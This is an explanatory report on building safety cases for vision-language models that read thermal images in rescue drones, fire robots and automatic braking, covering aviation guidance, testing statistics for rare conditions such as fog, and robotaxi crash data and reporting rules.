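EASA's rules are unfinished. EASA (2026) lists detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance proposed in June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. The main industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also delayed. SAE International (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target of December 31.

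EASA's principle is that the amount of evidence should grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the output, which is useful well beyond aircraft. If someone fully and independently checks an AI tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification, but it does if people act on the output unchecked. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself, and asks whether the person's role is realistic.

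However, aviation rules don't cover whether a rescue service's drone finds the missing person. There is even less guidance for robots that enter burning buildings. ASTM International, working with the US standards institute NIST, publishes test methods for response robots that measure capabilities such as mobility, radio range and camera sharpness. These methods don't require an argument that the robot's perception is safe in smoke. There appears to be no dedicated standard for making that argument, so a fire service would have to adapt UL 4600 or AMLAS and supply its own limits for smoke and heat.

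### One argument, two uses

Suppose a company wants to build two products that use a VLM to read thermal images. In one, the VLM advises the operator of a search drone, and in the other, it alone decides when a car brakes for people. The same seven premises could support both safety cases, but their requirements differ between the products. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Premise | Advising a drone operator | Triggering the brakes alone |
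|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | The team crosses off an area where the person is lying | The car hits someone, or brakes hard in front of traffic |
| Limits stated | Up to 48 m high, tree cover under 50%, ground below 20 °C | Up to 45 mph, road surface below 20 °C, no dense fog |
| Data representative | People lying still in coats, in similar terrain | People of every age, posture and type of clothing, in every season |
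| Errors bounded in each condition | Share of people that the model and operator find together | Misses at each distance, and false braking per hour |
| Loss of visibility detected | Software marks the ground as unsearched | The car notices before its speed is unsafe |
| Fallback safe | People watch the raw video or search on foot | The car slows, hands over or stops |
| Changes controlled | New field trial | New validation and, where the law requires it, new approval |

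### The case for the search drone

The safety case would mainly have to show that a team using the model finds at least as many people as it would without it. The list of hazards is easy to challenge, because someone has to imagine a hazard before listing it. A VLM might describe an unconscious walker as a person resting, and the operator might then move on. The company can prevent this by allowing only three outputs: "possible person here", "nothing found" and "cannot judge". But that removes much of the reason for using a VLM instead of a detector.

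A drone can measure its height and the temperature of the ground, and a map can supply the tree cover. But the drone cannot measure the contrast between the ground and a person nobody has found yet, because that depends on the person's coat. A limit on ground temperature can substitute for a limit on contrast, but it doesn't work if the person is wearing a cold, wet jacket. The company should therefore set its limits for the hardest-to-detect clothing it considers plausible, even if that rules out many warm evenings.

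Representative data are hard to collect because volunteers are warm and healthy. Someone who has lain in the rain for eight hours may be barely warmer than the grass, and staging that would be unethical. The evidence from animals is discouraging, since drones found only 14% of fresh carcasses in forest. A mannequin heated to chosen temperatures could provide some of the missing data if its heat pattern resembled a real body's.

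Bounding the errors in each condition requires many trials. Four levels of tree cover, three heights, three ground temperatures, three kinds of clothing and two postures make 216 combinations. Twenty trials of each would take 4,320 staged searches, and twenty may not be enough to bound the errors. Estimating only the average error across all combinations would take fewer trials, but the average would hide how much worse detection gets under dense trees. The company could instead test only the worst combinations, but it would first have to know which they are.

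The system shouldn't rely on the model alone to detect when an image is too poor to use. One of the VLMs tested on thermal video abstained on only 6% of questions that had no correct option. A simple separate program could measure the spread of temperatures in each frame and mark uniform frames as unsearched. It would not detect a single tree hiding a person in an otherwise sharp image, so the limit on tree cover has to address that case.

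The fallback is for people to search without the model, as they did before it existed. But after two years of relying on alarms, a team may have nobody left who is practised at watching thermal video. Regular exercises without the model would maintain that skill.

A safety case would have to show that changes to the prompt, the colour palette and the camera's software are controlled as well as changes to the model, because all of these are part of the version that the company tested. In the home-monitoring test, removing one cautious sentence from the prompt changed both the detection rate and the false alarms. But rescue services update equipment often and cannot repeat a large field trial each time. They could run a quick check on a fixed set of recordings and repeat the full trial only when the results of that check change, although recordings can't reveal a fault in a new camera.

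How much a safety case has to prove depends on what the operator does with the model's advice. Suppose an operator who watches all the footage finds 70% of people, and the model finds 60%. If their misses are independent, the two together find 88%. If the operator looks only at the model's alarms and wrongly rejects a tenth of the real ones, the team finds 54%, fewer than the operator would alone. A company could truthfully call the model advisory in either case. A safety case is easier to make for a model that only adds alarms while people keep watching. Once the team treats "nothing found" as grounds for leaving a valley, it needs strong evidence of recall in that night's conditions.

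### The case for automatic braking

False alarms matter far more in the braking product because nobody checks its output. A drone operator can cope with false alarms on 1% of frames, but a car that processes ten frames a second and brakes on each alarm would brake for nothing about every ten seconds. A limit of one false braking per 10,000 hours would allow only one false alarm in 360 million frames. Waiting for several frames to agree makes this target easier to meet but delays braking, a trade-off Uber made in Tempe. The hazard analysis has to treat false alarms and missed detections together, because reducing one usually increases the other.

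Stated limits are also harder to obey on a road. Sunlit asphalt may be as warm as skin while the shaded stretch under a bridge is much cooler, so the car could enter and leave its limits several times on one street, and it can't hand over to a driver each time. A workable limit would have to exclude whole periods, such as warm evenings, when people are also out walking.

Even a very large data set may lack the case that leads to a death. Uber's system did not account for a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Staged tests can add known cases like this one, but developers choose them by looking back at earlier crashes. The bounds on errors are limited in the same way, because they apply to the mix of people in the tests. A system with a low average miss rate could still miss every wheelchair user at 50 m.

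Lost visibility is difficult to detect with one kind of sensor. Fog with large droplets would weaken the thermal image for both the model and any monitor that uses the same camera, a common-cause failure. A radar could provide a comparison, but a carmaker that fitted one could also use it to trigger the brakes.

The safety case is weakest on what happens when the VLM fails. If only the VLM can trigger braking, the car cannot brake for a pedestrian on its own after a failure. In a supervised car the fallback is the driver, who may not see a darkly dressed person until they are 55 m away. A driverless car would have to stop, and to do so safely it would need to detect people on the hard shoulder. Its ISO 26262 ratings would all be high, because people could die, cars often drive at night, and nobody aboard could take over.

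Every change needs formal control. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a UN document on AI in vehicles treats a retrained model as a new version that the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before a controlled update. The cost of repeating this work may discourage a carmaker from correcting a known weakness quickly, so a strict rule can leave a dangerous version on the road longer.

The drone safety case is achievable with enough field trials and an operator who keeps watching. The braking case is not achievable at present because the system has no independent fallback. More testing could strengthen most of the case's premises, but providing a fallback requires a different design.

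### What is different about large general models

The argument so far applies to almost any model that processes thermal images. Large general models add four difficulties, and the first is that buyers rarely know what data the models were trained on. Even suppliers that publish a model's weights often keep the training data private. The buyer then cannot document the path from raw data to model, as EASA asks, or check whether the data included cold, motionless people. The training data may also include the test images. *IF-Bench* draws its images from 23 existing infrared datasets, and a model trained on some of them could score well without being able to interpret images from a new camera. Testing on new, unpublished recordings avoids this problem, but it doesn't explain why a model fails.

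Open-ended output makes a VLM harder to verify than a detector, which can produce only a limited set of marks. A VLM can produce any sentence, and other software has to turn that sentence into an action. Given "There may be a person, or a warm post", that software might raise an alarm or discard the message. Output can also vary between identical requests, as it sometimes did in the fall-detection study. A developer can restrict the answers to a short list and treat anything else as "cannot judge", but the VLM is then working as a detector, and a smaller specialised model may do that better, as SAM 3 did at counting people on ThermEval.

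Suppliers also update or withdraw hosted models on their own schedule. A newer version is not always better at the buyer's task. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected fewer laboratory falls than its predecessor. A safety case for a hosted model therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. A downloaded model running on the buyer's own hardware is more dependable but usually smaller.

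Response delay matters mainly for the car. If a thermal camera records a person 100 m ahead, a car travelling at 45 mph has about 3.5 seconds before it must be braking fully. Suppose a model usually responds in 0.3 seconds, but one response in a thousand takes 3 seconds. A car that sends ten requests a second will then face a 3-second delay about every 100 seconds, and will travel 60 m while it waits. The safety case has to state the longest delay and what the car does when a response is late. Running the model on a remote server makes the problem worse, because responses also depend on the mobile network.

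The standards also have a gap for remote models. According to BSI, ISO/PAS 8800 covers a vehicle's interactions with outside AI elements but not the development of those elements. Developers may use it as a reference where no other guidance exists. The carmaker is therefore responsible for evidence that only the supplier has.

### Should such models only advise?

On a cautious view, a general model should give advice and leave every safety-critical decision to a person or a simpler system. The FAA's first steps fit this view, since it prefers to begin with functions whose failure does little harm, which lets experience accumulate without putting many people at risk. But a person who formally makes the decision may not make it independently of the advice, as with the radiologists in the mammography study, and a driver with 1.3 seconds to react can't evaluate advice at all.

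Alternatively, a simpler, well-tested component can enforce limits on what the complex model does. Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in 2001, and ASTM F3269 sets out a version for aircraft, known as run-time assurance. The safety case then rests mainly on the simpler component. For example, if a VLM proposes a drone path into restricted airspace, a program that compares positions with a map can reject the path regardless of how the model produced it.

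A monitor works well for actions that a simple check can recognise as dangerous, such as an unsafe steering command, but badly for people the VLM has missed. To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor has to detect the pedestrian itself. If it can do so reliably, the car should brake on the monitor's detection. Otherwise, the monitor cannot be relied on to protect against the error that matters most.

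A one-way arrangement avoids much of this difficulty. The VLM may make the car drive more cautiously, but it may never cancel braking that radar or a dedicated detector has triggered. Suppose the VLM reports a person on the verge and the car slows from 45 to 35 mph. By the earlier calculation, if that person steps out 55 m ahead, the time available before the car must brake rises from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds. If the VLM misses the person, the car is no less safe than it would be without a VLM, provided that nobody has weakened the other sensors or raised the speed limit because of it. The company would still have to bound the false alarms, but gentle slowing is much less dangerous than an emergency stop.

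Regulators may not accept less evidence for a model because of the design of the system around it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a machine-learning component's assurance level to be reduced merely because it is part of a larger system, although the agency is exploring run-time monitors as one way of providing evidence. This rule is sensible where the monitor and the model share a camera, but it seems too strict for a model whose only output is a request to slow down, if the developer can show that the brakes work just as well with the model switched off.

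## How much testing is enough for rare conditions

A safety case for fog or unlit roads has to put an upper limit on how often the system fails in those conditions. The number of tests this requires can be calculated with simple statistics. It is usually far more than ordinary driving can supply, because serious failures are rare and so is fog.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system misses each pedestrian with probability p, and the misses are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a tester finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

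(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. To show fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If one miss occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 encounters in total.

A system that meets the target can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 person in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. One that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. The developer therefore needs either a system much better than the target or many more encounters.

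### From 275 million miles to 27.5 billion

The best-known use of this argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Based on the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the report calculates that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

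That is the minimum, and measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish a vehicle's safety before release.

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles. In an exchange on a safety engineering mailing list, one engineer read from the RAND graph that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. For example, a million miles in sunny weather would not support a claim about crash rates in fog.

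Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving. To show the same death rate in fog, the cars would need 275 million miles in fog, which would take 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving. That is about 100 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. If the cars were instead compared with human drivers in fog, and those drivers' death rate were three times the average, about 9 billion miles of ordinary driving would be enough.

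One objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers know about a car before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on the same mailing list, describes research on how much test driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose engineers think there is an 80% chance that a system misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it misses 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the chance that they have the better system rises to almost 99%. If they had given the better system a 20% chance at the start, it would rise to 83%. This reasoning can considerably reduce the testing needed, but the result depends on the starting figure, which needs evidence of its own. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

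### Thousands of frames from one night

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames is 50 minutes of video. If 40 people appear in it, each for about 750 frames, the developer has closer to 40 trials than to 30,000.

Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials with this formula:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

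Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ measures how similar the results are across frames of the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 frames count as about 80 independent trials, and no misses in that many trials supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 4%. All 40 people were also recorded on the same night, in the same fog and on the same road. If the size of the fog droplets determines whether the camera can record a person, the whole recording may count as a single trial.

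Software updates cause a similar problem, since miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Waymo mostly pools miles from all its releases, because separating them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but an update that made detection worse in fog would hardly change the pooled figure.

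### Tracks and fog chambers

The most direct way to reduce test mileage is to seek out the rare condition. GlobalSpec lists the alternatives suggested in the RAND report, including scenario tests, accelerated testing, simulators and pilot studies.

On a track, 300 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate in the scenario tested is below about 1%. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 50 hours. Tests with far fewer runs are common, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. A car that passes all 20 runs in a test could still fail up to 14% of the time.

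Track tests also cover only the scenarios that someone thinks to try. For example, the IIHS tests exposed the weakness to reflective strips because the researchers chose to include them.

Fog chambers let researchers control the droplets, as in the six fogs at Sandia. Most chambers are only tens of metres long, so researchers can test whether a sensor detects a stationary dummy, but not whether a car travelling at 45 mph stops for it. Track and chamber tests don't measure how often each kind of fog occurs on real roads, which a developer needs to know to turn failure rates into an overall risk.

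### What simulated miles can prove

A simulator can produce millions of foggy miles in a few days. But a million simulated encounters without a miss are evidence of a miss rate below 3 in a million only for simulated pedestrians in simulated fog. To draw any conclusion about real roads, the developer has to show that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

A detailed simulation can leave out perception entirely. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes with the open-source driving software Autoware and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. However, the planner was given the true position of every object and the true state of every traffic light, so the estimate covers only planning errors. A car whose planner did well in this test could still hit a pedestrian its cameras had missed.

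*Safe2Drive* (2026) does include perception. On 33 simulated routes on a stormy night, SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed parts of the scene on 16 routes. LEAD, which also has radar and lidar, did so on 7. The researchers suggest that cars may need these extra sensors in poor visibility. The result is consistent with the physics, but the two models differ in more than their sensors. The comparison would also unfairly favour LEAD if the simulated rain darkened the camera image but left the lidar data intact.

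Tests that add synthetic corruption to real images have the same weakness. Artificial darkness reduced the recall of several search detectors to zero. That is a good reason to distrust them at night, but the test does not measure their miss rate on a real hillside.

A developer can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenes on a track. Suppose that in fog with a β of 0.03 per metre, the camera first detects a dummy at 54 m in the simulator but at 40 m on the track. At 45 mph, with half a second's delay on a dry road, the car would stop with 15 m to spare in the simulator and 1 m on the track. The check would have to cover several fog densities, because a simulator that is accurate in thin fog may not be accurate in thick fog.

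Waymo also reconstructs real crashes in simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare directly. But crashes by human drivers can't include the kinds that only automated cars have, and Chandler is a desert city with little fog.

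### Running silently beside a human driver

A carmaker can also run the software in ordinary cars without letting it steer or brake, then compare its decisions with the driver's. This collects encounters quickly. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day and 1% of those miles are in fog, the fleet covers 30,000 foggy miles a day. With one pedestrian encounter every ten miles, it would record 30,000 encounters in ten days.

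It is hard to know when the software was wrong. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian and the software would not have, the recording shows a probable miss. But if neither detects someone at the roadside, nothing marks the moment for review. This is most likely in fog and darkness, where the driver's eyes and the camera have the same limits. Fitting some of the cars with lidar would provide a better reference at night, though less so in fog.

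Like the tests on recorded drives and drone flights, silent running also can't show what happens after the software acts.

### Near misses

Near misses, such as hard braking or passing within a metre of a pedestrian, happen much more often than crashes. They can reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is hurt. To predict crashes from them, a developer has to assume that the ratio of near misses to crashes is fairly stable.

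Waymo's figures show how much such ratios can vary, even between minor and serious crashes. Over the distance its cars had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury, 58 of them serious or fatal, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, so the human ratio would predict ten serious or fatal ones, but it had about three. The ratio overestimates Waymo's serious crashes here, but in fog it could underestimate them, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian hits them without slowing.

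Near-miss counts are least reliable when they depend on the car's own perception. A car that never detects a pedestrian won't brake hard for them or record a narrow gap. The count could therefore fall as fog thickens, even though the danger is rising.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits how many people a mistake can harm while the developer gathers evidence. Waymo usually begins in a new city with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only employees, and finally opens the service to the public. In Houston, Waymo opened it to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 riders had used it.

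Each stage tests the cars only in the weather that occurs during it. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without a specialist in Denver, and it opened the service there in September. That schedule could reveal problems with Denver's streets and summer storms, but not with driverless operation in winter. A developer could instead base each stage on the conditions covered, for example by keeping a specialist in the car in fog until the system has had 3,000 pedestrian encounters in fog without a miss. The public would wait longer for the full service, and until then the cars would have to avoid fog or carry a specialist.

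### How a good average can hide fog

Testing before release leaves gaps, so crash rates on public roads are also important evidence. An overall rate can look excellent even if the system is dangerous in one condition. The table gives invented crash rates per million miles for human drivers and an automated fleet.

| Drivers | Clear air, 99% of miles | Fog, 1% of miles | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
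| Human drivers | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.08 |
| Automated fleet | 0.8 | 24.0 | 1.03 |

A self-driving fleet could have 75% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but twice as many in fog. Over 50 million miles, it would have about 52 crashes, including 12 in fog, where human drivers would have had 6. An analyst could notice the problem in fog only by knowing how many miles the fleet had driven in it. Without that figure, the 12 crashes might just mean that the fleet operates in a foggy city.

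A company can also improve its average by suspending service in bad weather, as Waymo did during the November storms in San Francisco. That protects passengers, but the average for human drivers still includes those who drove through the storms.

### What the robotaxi figures show

Waymo has by far the most evidence of any robotaxi company. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same mix of local streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. It counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. The company says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that is the minimum for a fleet with no deaths.

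Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, based on fewer miles, support the general result. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In a later paper covering 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims are a different kind of check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. The two figures are close, so the advantage does not come mainly from comparing new vehicles with old ones.

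The most independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurers' institute IIHS. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to slightly higher in Austin, where there were only two crashes.

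None of these analyses gives a crash rate for darkness, rain or fog. Waymo (2023) wrote that meaningful comparisons between automated systems should account for weather and hours of operation. Its current figures adjust for location but not for time of day, because public data on human driving give only an annual average for each area. They also include no appreciable driving in snow. Waymo nevertheless said in a September 2026 announcement that its cars reduce the risk to people "stepping into a crosswalk at dusk". The pedestrian figure behind this claim covers all hours, and seven crashes are too few to break down by light and weather.

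Teoh and colleagues report that 26 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They warn that these shares don't measure risk, because nobody has published the miles driven in the dark.

Waymo's overall crash rate, which was 32% of the human rate, still gives an idea of how bad its night-time record could be. If Waymo and human drivers did the same share of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate there would be 0.32 × 41/27, or about 49% of the human rate. If Waymo's share were twice as large, its rate would be about 24% of the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if Waymo's share were just under half the human share, which is unlikely for a service that runs around the clock.

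This is fairly good evidence that Waymo's average does not hide a dangerous record on dark city streets. It does not cover unlit rural roads, or dawn and dusk, which the study counts as light. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, too few to estimate a rate, and the study has no separate figure for fog.

The best-known figure for dawn and dusk is still Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratio of 5.25. Yet in their raw data, the share of crashes at those hours was lower for automated and driver-assistance vehicles (3.5%) than for human drivers (4.9%). A second model, which used the full data without matching, also linked dawn and dusk to a higher chance that a crash involved an automated or driver-assistance vehicle. The result therefore depends on adjusting for other circumstances, but not on matching alone. The matched model gives automated vehicles an odds ratio of 0.335 in rain, but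 without mileage this does not show that they are safer there either.

### The US crash-reporting order

Much of this evidence exists because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has, since 2021, required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers crashes in which automated driving or level 2 driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

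The main recent changes took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out the present rules:

- Companies have five days, not one, to report the most serious crashes.
- A crash with driver assistance counts only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car strikes a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.
- A minor crash with automated driving counts if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle did the striking.

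In 2026, NHTSA asked to extend the order for three years. It received 14 comments, many proposing changes, and decided to keep the order in its current form.

Consumer Reports objects that manufacturers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. If a car using driver assistance hits a stopped truck in fog and has to be towed, the manufacturer need not report the crash as long as no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital. Such crashes could be an early sign that the system fails to detect fog. But the narrower rules also spare NHTSA many reports of trivial contacts like those the IIHS researchers had to remove by hand.

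The largest gap in the data is mileage. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a person supervises the car. Calculating the risk in fog would also require mileage by light and weather.

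*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash instead of their rate, so it can include every company. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison doesn't show which group crashes more often.

Jang also found ways the data can mislead. A researcher who selects crashes with no listed operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other, because Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, listed a remote operator. Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity, since companies also tow robotaxis that are barely damaged but can't resume driving by themselves. Excluding robotaxis with nobody inside removes about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries.

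Redaction makes the reports harder to use. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had removed information from nearly all the crash descriptions, and in some cases the whole text. A removed sentence about low sun or mist could have been the only evidence that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

### Disputes over Tesla's statistics

Tesla's figures are the most disputed. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the company's claims that FSD is up to ten times as safe as a human driver. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four main criticisms:

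- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed but compared them with human crashes that ended in a tow-away, a broader category.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30.
- Its automatic reporting can miss a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment.

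The first two choices clearly favour Tesla, although the letter doesn't calculate by how much. The third is more debatable. A driver who takes control eight seconds before a crash may be trying to escape a situation that FSD created, such as entering fog too fast, and Tesla's count would leave that crash out. But a 30-second limit also includes crashes that the driver alone caused. Publishing results for both limits would show how much the choice matters.

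The senators also say that only Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crashes, but the IIHS finding suggests that redaction is common and that Tesla differs mainly in how much it removes. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redacted federal records leave the public unsure what can be learned from these deaths. As with NHTSA's inquiry into FSD's visibility warnings, outsiders cannot check the most relevant evidence.

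The letter asks NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type, operating conditions and some incidents that are not crashes. If operating conditions included light and weather, researchers could calculate the rates that are now missing. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a means of comparing companies. The order can serve that purpose without mileage data, but researchers need mileage to test a company's claim to be safer than human drivers.

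### Reporting for drones and fire robots

Drone reporting rules cover physical accidents. Under Part 107, a US pilot must report a flight to the FAA within ten days if it seriously injures someone, makes anyone lose consciousness, or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The pilot doesn't have to report a flight in which the drone passes over an injured hiker without detecting them, because the flight didn't cause the injury.

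There appears to be no national reporting system specifically for firefighting robots. Investigators would probably examine a robot that injured a firefighter, but not one that passed an unconscious person in smoke and reported the room empty. Manufacturers and fire services may keep their own records, but without a shared format, ten services that each had one unexplained miss might never learn that they have the same problem.

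A rescue service could start with a simple log of every search, including the area covered, height, ground temperature, and tree cover or smoke density. If the missing person later turns up in an area the drone or robot had searched, the service can record a miss and those conditions. The log would still undercount misses, because some people are never found.
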